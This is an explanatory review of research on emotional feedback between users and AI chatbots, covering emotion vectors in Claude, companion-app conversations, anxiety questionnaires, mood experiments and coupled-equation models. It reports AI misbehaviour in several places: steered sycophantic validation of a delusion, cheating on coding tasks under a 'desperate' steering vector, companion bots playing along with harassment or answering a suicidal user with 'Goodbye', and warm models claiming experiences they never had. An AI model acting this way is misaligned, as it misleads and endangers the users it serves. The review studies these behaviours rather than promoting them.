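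Across all the emotions, high arousal in one speaker tended to go with low arousal in the other (a correlation of −0.47), but valence showed no such relation (0.07). In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes an excited message full of exclamation marks. The "happy" vector was active during both the message and the reply, but the "calm" vector was active only during the reply. Claude had matched the user's happiness but lowered the intensity, a change that a measure of valence alone would not detect.

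These patterns could partly reflect Claude Sonnet 4.5's habits as a writer of dialogue. The model wrote the dialogues itself, and it may have been better at writing pairs of emotions that usually go together, such as an angry person and an apologetic assistant. Those habits probably influence its real replies too.

### No lasting mood

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls the model's emotion vectors "local", meaning that they track the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the vectors track the character's fear and may then return to the assistant's tone.

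Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a pattern that would track a character's emotion continuously, even while the character talked about something else. They trained a classifier on invented dialogues, including some where a character hid an emotion or discussed a neutral topic. It did well on new dialogues of the same kind, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. The team could not rule out a lasting state in some other form, but they think the model may instead retrieve earlier emotions from the conversation when they become relevant.

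An assistant differs from a person in a bad mood in that deleting a user's early outburst from the conversation should remove most of its direct effect on later replies. Any replies the outburst had already influenced would remain.

### Warmth and agreement

An assistant's tone can also affect how readily it agrees. In an example from Anthropic's summary, a user writes that everything is terrible, and the "loving" vector becomes active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. In a separate experiment, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher.

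In one case, a user believed their paintings predicted future events. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions. With more of the "loving" vector, it suggested the user might be "painting with extraordinary intuition", and with less, it rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. With less of the "calm" vector, it swore and told the user to see a psychiatrist at once.

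Sad messages might therefore make an assistant more likely to validate the user's beliefs as well as offer comfort. The experiment does not show this, because the team set the vectors' strength artificially. A sad message may not activate the "loving" vector strongly enough to change how much Claude agrees.

Users can react only to the text, and the text doesn't always show which emotion vectors are active in the model. In some coding tasks, steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more often while its writing stayed composed. Researchers therefore need to measure what assistants write to people as well as study the model's internals.

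### What companion chatbots wrote back

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) measured how a chatbot's tone changes with the user's mood in more than 30,000 conversations with companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. Users had posted screenshots of these conversations on Reddit between January 2022 and December 2023. An image-reading model transcribed the screenshots with about 90% accuracy, and a second model, trained on Reddit comments, scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions.

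On average, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than the users and less anger and disgust, but also slightly more sadness.

To measure mirroring, or coupling, the team estimated the slope between the score of a user's message and the score of the chatbot's reply. The slope was 0.333 for joy, so a user's message that scores 0.6 higher goes with a reply that scores 0.2 higher. For anger the slope was 0.113, so the same rise goes with a reply that scores about 0.07 higher.

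| Emotion | Slope | Chatbots' average compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | Higher |
| Love | 0.308 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.166 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | No clear difference |

(In their text, Chu and colleagues give the range as 0.089 to 0.333, but the value for surprise in their own table is lower.)

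All eight slopes are positive, so the chatbots mirrored every emotion to some extent, but all are far below 1. The slope for joy is about three times that for anger.

The true links between users' moods and the assistant's tone are probably stronger than these estimates, because misreading some of the users' messages makes the measured link weaker. If the program that classifies emotions recognises joy more reliably than anger, its errors also cause part of the difference between the links measured for those two emotions.

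The slopes may also reflect more than the chatbot's response to the user's mood. If a user and a chatbot are acting out a battle scene, both will write angrily because the story requires it. An earlier message from the chatbot may also have set the tone for both the user's message and the next reply. Chu and colleagues found that users' and chatbots' emotions followed each other more closely within real conversations than in randomly matched pairs, but a shared story would produce that too.

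Another of their results is weak evidence. They compared the mix of emotions in each message with the mix in its reply, found an average similarity of 0.46, and tested whether this was above zero. Since none of the emotion scores can be negative, the similarity can't be negative, and any overlap would push the average above zero.

### Sudden anger and abuse

Chu and colleagues also looked at how chatbots replied to a sudden burst of emotion, which they defined as the first message in which a user's score for an emotion passed 0.5. For each of the eight emotions, the chatbots' next replies scored higher on that emotion than their replies usually did. The team calls this escalation and concludes that chatbots "amplify" users' emotions.

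The comparison sets the chatbots' replies against the chatbots' own average, so it does not support that conclusion. Suppose that average is 0.05 for anger, the user's furious message scores 0.70, and the reply scores 0.12. The reply is more than twice as angry as usual but far calmer than the user's message. The slopes suggest that roughly this happened, and that the chatbots expressed the user's emotion at a lower level.

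About 27% of the conversations contained a message that OpenAI's moderation program rated as extreme for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm. The chatbots' moderation scores rose with the users', with slopes of 0.116 for harassment and 0.209 for sexual content. The team used GPT-4.1 to classify the replies to these extreme messages, and it labeled roughly 60% to 70% of the replies to sexual and violent messages as playing along, and about 45% of the replies to harassment. Refusals were under 10% in each case. These shares are rough, because GPT-4.1 matched human labels only 61% of the time.

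About 12% of replies to messages about self-harm were polite refusals, and about 27% were incoherent or didn't really answer. One chatbot replied "Goodbye" to a user who said they planned to attempt suicide. An emotion-scoring program would find little emotion in that reply, so a reply that barely mirrors the user's emotion can still be unsafe.

When one user swore at a chatbot, it wrote that it "screams in rage" and demanded to know what the user's problem was, whereas Claude tends to apologise. A likely reason is that companion apps often present the chatbot as a fictional character, and an insulted character in a story shouts back. How strongly a user's mood affects the assistant's tone may therefore depend as much on the character it is playing as on the model itself.

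The screenshots are also an unusual sample because people post conversations that are funny, shocking or touching. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme exchanges are overrepresented. A user who complains and gets a calm, useful answer has little reason to share it, so the data may exaggerate how often chatbots return anger. Half the conversations had five messages or fewer, too short to show a mood developing. Users were the first to pass the 0.5 threshold for seven of the eight emotions, which suggests that they usually set the tone, but the screenshots may omit an earlier message that provoked them. The apps have also changed since 2023. The slopes are useful early estimates for companion chatbots, but they may not hold for a general assistant today.

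### "State anxiety" after distressing text

Researchers have also given models psychological questionnaires. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024. It used a standard 20-item questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4 according to how they feel at that moment. Total scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in people.

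With no other text, GPT-4 scored 30.8. When a first-person account of about 300 words describing a traumatic event came before each item, the average rose to 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the traumatic account, the average was 44.4, still well above 30.8. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these answers and don't claim that GPT-4 felt anxious.

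In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) repeated the experiment on four newer models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In all four, scores rose after the traumatic accounts and fell after the relaxation texts. In the first experiment, even a neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, had lowered GPT-4's score somewhat, but this result did not reappear.

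Schulz and Scheuber then tested whether models might just be producing the answers that their training data makes likely, since that data includes a great deal of writing about trauma and relaxation, including how people answer questionnaires afterwards. They asked the three models that did not come from GPT-4's developer to predict how a person would score after reading the texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, but not the score for each text. All three also answered that they did not know the original study. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text. The predictions did not match the original fall after the vacuum-cleaner manual, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast.

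If distressing text makes a model write more anxiously, users will read the anxious writing whatever caused it, so the explanation matters less for a feedback loop than for psychiatry. The bigger problem is that filling in a questionnaire is unlike answering a user. A first-person account of an ambush followed by "I am tense" invites the model to answer as the narrator. In a chat, the user describes the ambush, and Claude's separate representation of the user's fear tends to produce reassurance. The rise from 30.8 to 67.8 on the questionnaire therefore does not imply that assistants become anxious when users describe something terrible.

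A second experiment comes closer to measuring tone. Researchers at TU Dresden used written prompts to induce seven negative states, including sadness, anger and worry, in several models (TU Dresden, 2026). After the sadness prompts, the models completed sentences more negatively. Mindfulness exercises then reduced the models' ratings of the induced states. But Schulz and Scheuber point out that, in the Dresden data, the mindfulness text also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had not received the negative prompts. The exercise may simply make any model give calmer answers, whether or not a negative state was induced first.

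These effects last only while the distressing text stays in the model's input, which agrees with Sofroniew and colleagues' finding of no lasting mood. The traumatic account was still in the input when GPT-4 answered, which may be why relaxation did not bring its score all the way back to the starting level. Likewise, an assistant's replies may remain somewhat affected by a user's venting after the user calms down.

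### Why one much-repeated finding is unreliable

In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, and reported an "emotional rebound" in which negative prompts mostly got neutral or positive answers. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper about how chatbots should recover from errors, cites this as evidence that chatbots over-correct when users are negative.

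The experiment hardly varied emotion. The positive version of one question was "It's obvious that coffee improves concentration, isn't it?" In the negative version, the user called the same claim dubious and asked GPT-4 to agree. The two users believe different things, but neither sounds happy or upset. Bardol also had GPT-4 rate its own answers as affirmative, negative or neutral on the question. An answer that coffee does help would therefore count as positive even if its tone was cold.

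The abstract's figures also conflict with the paper's tables. According to the abstract, about 14% of the answers to negative prompts were negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive, but those are the percentages for all 156 prompts. Bardol's table for the negative prompts gives 11.5%, 53.8% and 34.6%. The abstract also reports that the effect disappeared on sensitive topics, but another table shows that 67% of the answers to negative prompts on those topics were negative, compared with none of the answers to positive prompts. The study should not count as evidence that assistants counterbalance a user's mood.

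A proper test would keep the request and the user's beliefs fixed, vary only the emotion, and have people or a separate program judge the tone of the replies. For example, a user could ask for the same spreadsheet repair calmly, cheerfully and furiously. Repeating the request at several levels of anger would directly measure how strongly the assistant's tone responds to the user's.

Researchers who score the replies must also decide how much mirroring is desirable. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likeable assistants are, rewards it. For a user who has just got into MIT, its scoring guide gives high marks to a reply with "perfect emotional mirroring" and low marks to "That's nice." The guide also penalises replies that "invalidate or contradict user feelings". Because it scores mirroring and validation together, an assistant that stayed warm while disagreeing with an angry user could lose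 marks. These rules for judging replies do not show how assistants behave.

### When the assistant hears the user's voice

Voice could make an assistant more responsive to mood. Some voice assistants first turn speech into text and pass only the words to the language model, so a trembling "I'm fine" looks the same as a calm one. Others feed the sound itself into the model, which can then also use pitch, pace and pauses. Hatfield's group found that such non-verbal signs affected people's own feelings more than another person's stated feelings did. An assistant that can use these signs can respond to more of the user's emotion, and if it also speaks with expression, it has more ways to respond.

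*Embodied Empathy* (2026) describes an experimental therapy system in which sixteen people spoke to animated characters in augmented reality. The characters' expressions were meant to mirror the users' moods. Several users found this accurate and engaging. However, one said that a character representing a child sometimes took on an intense pose of fear or anxiety that felt "weird and unexpected", and another said that the characters sometimes reacted to neutral remarks. The study is small and does not isolate the effect of vocal tone. One participant said the character's mood changed after they told the system about their own, so the words alone may have caused the change.

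Errors like these could start an emotional exchange. An assistant that mistakes a tired voice for a frightened one may respond with concern about a fear the user never had. If that concern unsettles the user, their next message will contain real worry for the assistant to detect.

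## How the assistant's tone changes the user's mood

A feedback loop also requires the assistant's tone to affect the user's mood. People often feel better after talking to an assistant, but contagion is only one possible reason. The assistant may have solved their problem, or they may have welcomed the attention. A few experiments have varied a chatbot's tone. In the largest, a warmer tone improved people's mood, but only slightly.

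### Chatting compared with keeping a journal

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared chatting with an AI to journaling in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. In December 2023 and January 2024, 334 people in the United States each had three conversations with GPT-4 on randomly chosen topics. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the full list of topics, spending about a minute on each. After every conversation or entry, participants rated their happiness at that moment from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

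Both groups shared twelve topics, ranging from gratitude and a perfect day to guilt, depression and hurt feelings. Like the journal writers, the chat users began by answering the topic question. GPT-4 then replied, under hidden instructions to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help users explore their emotions. The conversations lasted four to six minutes, with about four messages from each side.

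People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the gap was widest on the most negative ones. The researchers ranked the topics by how happy people were after journaling about each. After adjusting for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression, they found that happiness fell by 2.6 points with each step down this ranking in the journal group, but by only 0.9 points in the chat group. By that estimate, the two groups were almost equally happy after discussing gratitude, at the top of the ranking, but the chat group was about 18 points happier after discussing hurt feelings, at the bottom.

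The chat users' first messages, written before GPT-4 had replied, were about as long as the journal entries and just as positive or negative. This suggests that the later conversation caused at least part of the gap between the two groups.

But the researchers recruited the chat users and journal writers separately instead of assigning people at random. The chat users were older on average (45 against 37), and 43% were women, compared with 62% of the journal writers. The statistical adjustment accounts for those differences but not for unmeasured ones. Participants also didn't rate their happiness just before each conversation, so the study cannot show how much a given chat changed anyone's mood.

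Timing is another problem. Journal writers rated their happiness right after spending a minute recalling a painful episode, while chat users had several more minutes between recalling a similar episode and giving their rating. Some of the chat users' distress may have worn off by itself, which would matter most for the most painful topics. A group that kept writing for five minutes on each topic would have been a fairer comparison.

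Users were happier after conversations in which GPT-4 had been more positive, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the users had been. But the researchers did not randomise GPT-4's tone, which depended on what users wrote, so the tone may not have caused the difference in mood. For example, a user who mentions making up with a brother gives GPT-4 a reason to be warm and probably feels good about the reconciliation anyway.

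### Happiness and the user's own messages

To explain the results, Heffner's team used prediction error, the difference between what happens and what a person expected. Earlier experiments had found that people's happiness rises briefly when an outcome is better than expected. The team treated the tone of each message a user wrote as an outcome.

A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The expected score for a user's first message was 5, or neutral. For every later message, the expected score was whatever that user's first message had scored.

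Suppose a user writes about a close friend who didn't invite them to her wedding, and the four messages score 2, 4, 5 and 6, in that order. The table applies the study's weights to this conversation, treating each weight as points of happiness per point of prediction error.

| User's message | Score | Expected score | Prediction error | Weight | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | −3 | 2.20 | −6.6 |
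| Middle two, averaged | 4.5 | 2 | +2.5 | 0.55 | +1.4 |
| Last | 6 | 2 | +4 | 0.97 | +3.9 |

The user ends up 1.3 points less happy than if every message had been neutral. A journal writer with the same opening has no later messages to offset it and ends up 6.6 points less happy. The weight for the middle messages was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The team fitted the model only to the chats, but the model also predicted happiness in the journal group fairly well, with a correlation of 0.47.

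This model does not include GPT-4's messages. In it, users whose writing became more positive tended to report being happier, which links expressed to felt emotion. Their writing could have become more positive because of GPT-4's tone, because of its questions, or because they had finished describing the worst part. "Expected" is also an assumption, since nobody asked users what they expected. In a message-by-message analysis, GPT-4's tone did predict the tone of the user's next message, but this was also a correlation.

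### Experiments that change the assistant's manner

To isolate contagion, an experiment would have to randomise the tone of the replies and keep their content the same. For example, every user with a broken spreadsheet would get the same fix and the same acknowledgement of the problem, but in a cheerful, flat or exasperated tone. Users would rate their mood privately before and after. The closest experiments with language models each change something besides tone.

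The best evidence on felt mood comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. For four weeks, participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about government policy. They rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation.

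The warm versions left people in a mood 2.5 percentage points more positive than the cold versions did, though the gap shrank over the month. Because the assignment was random, the assistant's tone very probably caused the difference.

However, the warm and cold versions differed in much more than cheerfulness. The warm versions joked, showed interest in the user, and talked about themselves, sometimes claiming experiences that no program could have had. Users also felt about 10 points better understood by the warm versions. So users may have caught the assistant's positive tone or just enjoyed the attention. More useful advice is a less likely explanation, because users rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful.

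An effect of 2.5 points is small for such a large difference in manner, and far smaller than the 18-point gap between chatting and journaling about hurt feelings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the smaller one comes from comparing two kinds of assistant across many topics. Still, an assistant's manner seems to account for only part of any improvement in mood.

Other experiments have looked at what users write. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026), Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had 89 people chat with two versions of GPT-4 in random order. One wrote like an anxious person, using words such as "worry" and "nervous", and the other was relaxed and upbeat. The researchers limited the model's memory of the conversation to the last eight turns to stop either version from drifting towards the user's language.

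Participants wrote fewer negative messages to the relaxed version (a moderate effect of 0.50 standard deviations) and slightly more positive ones (0.29). In a second experiment, an extroverted version was far more positive than an introverted one, but users' tone did not detectably differ between the two. Cheerfulness alone may therefore not explain the first result.

In a third experiment, 100 people talked to one version of GPT-4.1 that matched their personality and one that had the opposite personality. The matching version was more positive on average, and users again wrote more positively to it. But they also liked it more, which could have made their messages more positive.

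The anxious version also gave users worries to respond to, and the program that scored the messages may have counted polite sympathy as negative. Castiello and colleagues scored the messages but did not measure the users' moods.

The tone users express doesn't always follow the assistant's. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, one chatbot used a much more positive tone than the other, but the women's language did not differ significantly between the two. The comparison included only about forty chats, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

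### Expecting a machine to have no feelings

Customer service experiments have come closer to changing only the chatbot's tone. In *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang (2022) report three laboratory experiments, conducted in 2019 and 2020 according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. The emotional chatbots used words such as "delighted" and "happy", along with more exclamation marks.

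In the first experiment in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. Each dealt with either a human agent or a bot, and the agent was either neutral or positive. Positive emotion improved their ratings of the service when the agent was human but had no effect when it was a bot.

In the second study, 88 people imagined returning a textbook. Those who wanted a sociable exchange tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who just wanted to get the return done rated the service worse because of its cheerfulness.

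The third experiment, with 177 students, examined the reason. Elizabeth Han explained in Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* that customers did catch positive emotion from the bot. But the bot's cheerfulness clashed with their belief that machines cannot feel, which lowered their ratings. On average, the two effects cancelled out. Contagion can therefore occur even when a cheerful tone doesn't change customers' average ratings.

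*The Smiling Chatbot*, a doctoral dissertation (Prinz, 2022), reports six further studies, including one that recorded facial reactions in a laboratory. In these studies too, a chatbot's positive emotion spread to customers, but service ratings also improved. The effect depended on the customer's personality and the chatbot's avatar. Prinz agrees with Han and colleagues that contagion occurs, but not on how much it improves ratings. Both tested only positive emotion, so their results don't show whether an irritated chatbot would irritate its users.

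Customers' expectations may have changed since then. A third of the participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. People used to expressive assistants should find a delighted one less jarring, so the negative effect on ratings may be weaker today, though it is unlikely to have disappeared. Participants in that experiment preferred moderately warm versions to the warmest one, and the researchers suggest that extreme warmth went beyond what people expect from a machine.

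Expectations also depend on the situation. In *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 51 people judged unemotional, moderately emotional and deeply emotional replies in twelve everyday scenarios. They often valued deep empathy but preferred more restraint in some scenarios. The study did not test whether the preferred replies would improve anyone's mood.

### Choosing between an AI and a human listener

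In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that the user wanted to talk to an AI. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, and told them which.

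The text conversations lasted five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Human listeners received the same instructions as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic. The combined analysis included 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human.

Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher than those who got a human. On seven-point scales, the difference was 0.7 points for empathy, 1.1 for enjoyment and 1.2 for satisfaction. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no significant advantage in empathy or enjoyment, and only a 0.5-point advantage in satisfaction.

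Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to how choosing an AI affected people's experience of the replies, rather than to the replies themselves. A language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic whether or not the user had chosen an AI.

That does not prove that getting one's choice improves a conversation. People who choose an AI differ from those who choose a human in other ways, including how judgmental they expect a human listener to be. Among people who talked to a human, getting their choice made no significant difference. Existing attitudes towards AI could explain both results.

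The human listeners were also strangers who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI. A close friend might have done much better. Participants rated their current emotions afterwards, but the main results concern conversation quality, so they don't show which partner improved mood more.

Equally empathetic replies can affect people differently. Most users of deployed assistants have chosen to use them, so they may respond more strongly than people assigned to one in an experiment. One conversation can also influence whether people choose an AI for the next. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human.

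### Three explanations for a better mood

There are at least three reasons why the user in the wedding example might feel better after a chat. The user may catch the assistant's relaxed, positive tone. They may feel understood, because the assistant has grasped how much the friendship meant to them. Or the assistant may suggest another reading of the situation, for example that the friend invited only family. Only the first is contagion as defined here. To separate the three, an experiment would have to change one at a time:

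| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the tone | The emotion in the wording | The acknowledgement and the advice |
| Feeling understood | Whether the reply takes up what the user wrote | The tone and the advice |
| Reinterpreting the problem | Whether the reply offers another reading of events | The tone and the acknowledgement |

The large gap that Heffner and colleagues found on negative topics fits all three explanations. An unhappy user's tone is further from the assistant's, so there is more positive emotion to catch. The user also has more need to be understood and more to reinterpret. GPT-4's instructions called for both empathy and reflection, which encouraged all three effects.

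The customer-service experiments are the best evidence that users catch the assistant's tone, because a cheerful phrase such as "delighted to help" neither shows understanding nor offers a new way to see the problem. But the problem in those experiments was a missing parcel, which is mild, so they don't show whether a cheerful tone would help someone in real distress.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* gives some reason to doubt that users mainly catch cheerfulness from chatbots. It combined trials with adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots slightly reduced negative feelings, by 0.27 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on positive ones (0.03), which should have risen if users mainly caught cheerfulness. The evidence is indirect because these trials compared chatbots with control groups and did not vary the chatbots' tone.

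Feeling understood depends partly on whether a reply is specific. *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* compared generic chatbot replies with replies that responded to what the user had written. The responsive replies made people feel more emotionally validated, whether or not the researchers had labelled the chatbot an expert. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's manner instead and found that this also affected how well people felt understood. Tone is therefore hard to separate from feeling understood, since users may take a warm tone as a sign that the assistant has understood them.

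Evidence for reinterpretation comes mostly from chatbots designed to encourage it. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), a chatbot guided people to rethink a stressful situation, and afterwards they were more inclined to see stress as something that could help them. Catching a cheerful tone would not readily explain this change in how people interpret stress. However, the study compared the same people before and after, so the chatbot's company could also have helped.

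*MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared two chatbots for managing stress, one of which could use data from a ring that users wore. Users' moods became more pleasant and calmer by similar amounts with both. The study suggests that the guided reflection and coping exercises in both chatbots may have been responsible. But both chatbots also kept users company, and the study had no group that talked to a chatbot without those exercises.

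All three processes can also make a mood worse. A user may catch a gloomy tone, feel misunderstood, or adopt a more painful reading of events. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, compared people's moods before and after 200 conversations. On a standard questionnaire, only positive feelings rose by at least five points in 71 conversations, only negative feelings did in 40, and 78 showed no meaningful change.

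In the remaining 11 conversations, participants ended up feeling both more positive and more negative than before. Validation could do this by making the user feel understood but also angrier at the friend. A single valence score would average the two changes and might show almost no change.

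## Whether the two effects together amplify or settle

An assistant's tone partly follows the user's, and the user's mood partly follows the assistant's. Whether an outburst then grows or fades depends on the combined strength of these two effects and on how long each party's tone would last without the other. The best estimates, which come from short conversations with GPT-4, put the average loop well within the range where outbursts fade. Such a loop can still keep a user gloomier or more cheerful than they would otherwise be, and the average may not describe every user.

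### Equations from research on couples

The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray studied the same problem in married couples, who also react to each other turn by turn. In *Mathematics of marital conflict*, they and Cook, Tyson and other colleagues described each spouse by a set point, inertia and an influence function. The set point is the tone a spouse would settle at without the partner's influence. Inertia is the share of a spouse's tone that carries over from one turn to the next. The influence function describes how the partner's tone affects the spouse's.

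In the simplest version for a chat, the influence functions are straight lines:

user's next tone = p × user's last tone + k × assistant's last tone

assistant's next tone = q × assistant's last tone + m × user's last tone

Each party's tone is measured as a distance from its usual level. The numbers p and q measure how much of each party's own tone carries over, and the couplings k and m measure how strongly each party's tone affects the other's.

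Foryś (2016), in *Time Delays and the Gottman, Murray et al. Model of Marital Interactions*, restates Murray's condition for such a loop to settle. In these symbols, it is:

k × m < (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A disturbance in tone grows if more of it comes back after passing through both the user and the assistant than fades. The faster each one's tone would return to normal by itself, the more of the disturbance fades.

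Without carry-over, a disturbance grows only if the product of the couplings is greater than 1. Carry-over lowers that threshold. If both parties keep half of their tone from one message to the next, a product above one quarter is enough.

This form of the condition applies when both couplings have the same sign. If the assistant became calmer as the user became more agitated, one coupling would be negative, and the loop would settle unless the reactions were very strong.

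### Estimates from conversations with GPT-4

Heffner and colleagues also estimated all four numbers in their study of chatting and journaling. They predicted each party's tone from the previous tone of both, using the messages' 0-to-10 scores.

The carry-over was 0.21 for users and 0.18 for GPT-4, and the coupling was 0.35 in each direction.

The two couplings multiply to 0.12, far below the limit of 0.65 that the carry-over sets. This calculation puts Heffner and colleagues' estimates into the couples equations, which they did not do. The table below uses the same method for a user who starts 4 points below their usual tone and an assistant that starts at its usual tone.

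| Step | User's distance from usual tone | Assistant's distance from usual tone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.84 | −1.40 |
| 2 | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

By the third step, the user and the assistant are equally far below their usual tones, and each later step leaves about 55% of the disturbance. This 0.55 is the larger of the equations' two roots, which determine how fast disturbances shrink. Whatever the starting point, less than 5% of a disturbance remains after five steps. Equal couplings would amplify a disturbance only if they were above about 0.80, more than twice the estimate.

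The average conversation had 3.8 pairs of messages, so most ended before a fifth step. The calculation therefore extrapolates from short chats and provides little evidence about conversations that last an evening.

The choice of scale does not affect the result. Converting scores to standard deviations, for example, would raise one coupling and lower the other by the same factor, so their product would stay the same.

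The timing of replies matters more. Heffner and colleagues define the lag only as the previous time step, so GPT-4's reply could be paired with the message it answers or with the one before. In the original couples equations, the wife speaks first and the husband reacts to what she has just said. Foryś proves that the condition for settling is the same whether he reacts to that remark, to her remark from the round before, or partly to both. With the same four numbers, immediate replies would only make the disturbance fade faster, with about 42% of it remaining after each step.

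However, if the estimate did pair replies with older messages, GPT-4's immediate reaction to the user could be much stronger than 0.35. Even then, the loop would probably settle. If the assistant matched its user point for point, its coupling would be 1, and multiplying that by the users' coupling of 0.35 gives 0.35, still well below 0.65. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how strongly users react to the assistant, which is also the harder coupling to establish without randomising GPT-4's tone.

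### How a damped loop can still hold a mood down or up

In a damped loop, the effect of a single outburst fades, but a steady influence continues to have an effect. For example, an assistant that is more positive than the user in every message keeps pushing the user's mood in a positive direction.

Heffner and colleagues measured this positive offset by comparing whole conversations. On the 0-to-10 scale, GPT-4's tone followed the line

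assistant's tone = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's tone

which gives these values:

| User's tone | Assistant's tone | Positive offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |

GPT-4's tone rose and fell with its users' tone, but GPT-4 was still more positive than any user whose tone scored below about 9.5. The gap was largest for the unhappiest users.

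This reading assumes that the line uses raw scores, not each user's distance from the average. The other results support that assumption. GPT-4 was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, as the raw line implies. If the scores were distances from the average, GPT-4's tone towards a typical user would be 3.90, which is on the negative side of neutral. That is unlikely for a chatbot instructed to be empathic and talking mostly about topics such as gratitude and romance.

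Part of the pattern is probably statistical. Errors in scoring the users' messages flatten such a line and so exaggerate the offset for unhappy users. GPT-4 also had little room to be more positive than a user already near 10.

The couples equations show what a steady offset can do. Suppose a user's set point is 3 on the same scale, and a neutral message, scored 5, pulls nobody in either direction. With the carry-over and couplings from the GPT-4 study, the outcome depends on the assistant's own set point. (The set points are invented for illustration.)

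| Assistant's set point | Where the user settles | Where the assistant settles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

All three loops are equally damped, but the user with a gloomy assistant settles at 1.4, lower than either party would alone, and stays there for as long as the conversation continues. Even the neutral assistant leaves the user a little worse off, because it mirrors some of the user's gloom back. In this example, the user benefits only if the assistant's set point is above about 5.9.

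The real conversations moved in the direction expected from a cheerful set point. On the four most negative topics, users' tone rose by 0.94 points with each exchange and GPT-4's by 0.82. On the positive topics, users' tone fell by 0.37 points per exchange while GPT-4's barely changed. But some of this would have happened whatever GPT-4 replied. The study asked people to describe a time when someone hurt them deeply, or a perfect day, so their opening messages were unusually negative or positive, and later ones would tend to be milder.

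The effect on felt emotion may also be small. Users whose tone was one point more positive over a conversation reported only about 1.2 points more happiness on a scale from 0 to 100. If that relationship were causal, the cheerful assistant in the example, which lifts the user's tone by 0.6 points, would raise the user's happiness by less than one point.

### Writing stories with a model

GPT-4's instructions to be empathic may have strengthened its mirroring. Two studies of story-writing found weaker couplings without such instructions.

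In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing*, Fundal and Bizzoni (2026) analysed 87 English stories, each written by one person and one model (a version of GPT, Claude, Llama or Qwen). The person and the model took ten turns each, adding 25 to 30 words per turn, and the participants knew that their partner was a model. A program scored the valence of each passage by how close it was in meaning to lists of positive and negative words.

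When a person's passage was one point more positive, the model's next passage was 0.232 points more positive. When the model's passage was one point more positive, the person's next passage was about 0.091 points more positive. The models' passages were also 0.093 points more positive overall, roughly a quarter of the typical spread in scores. Claude wrote darker passages than the other models, but the four models did not differ detectably in how strongly they mirrored people.

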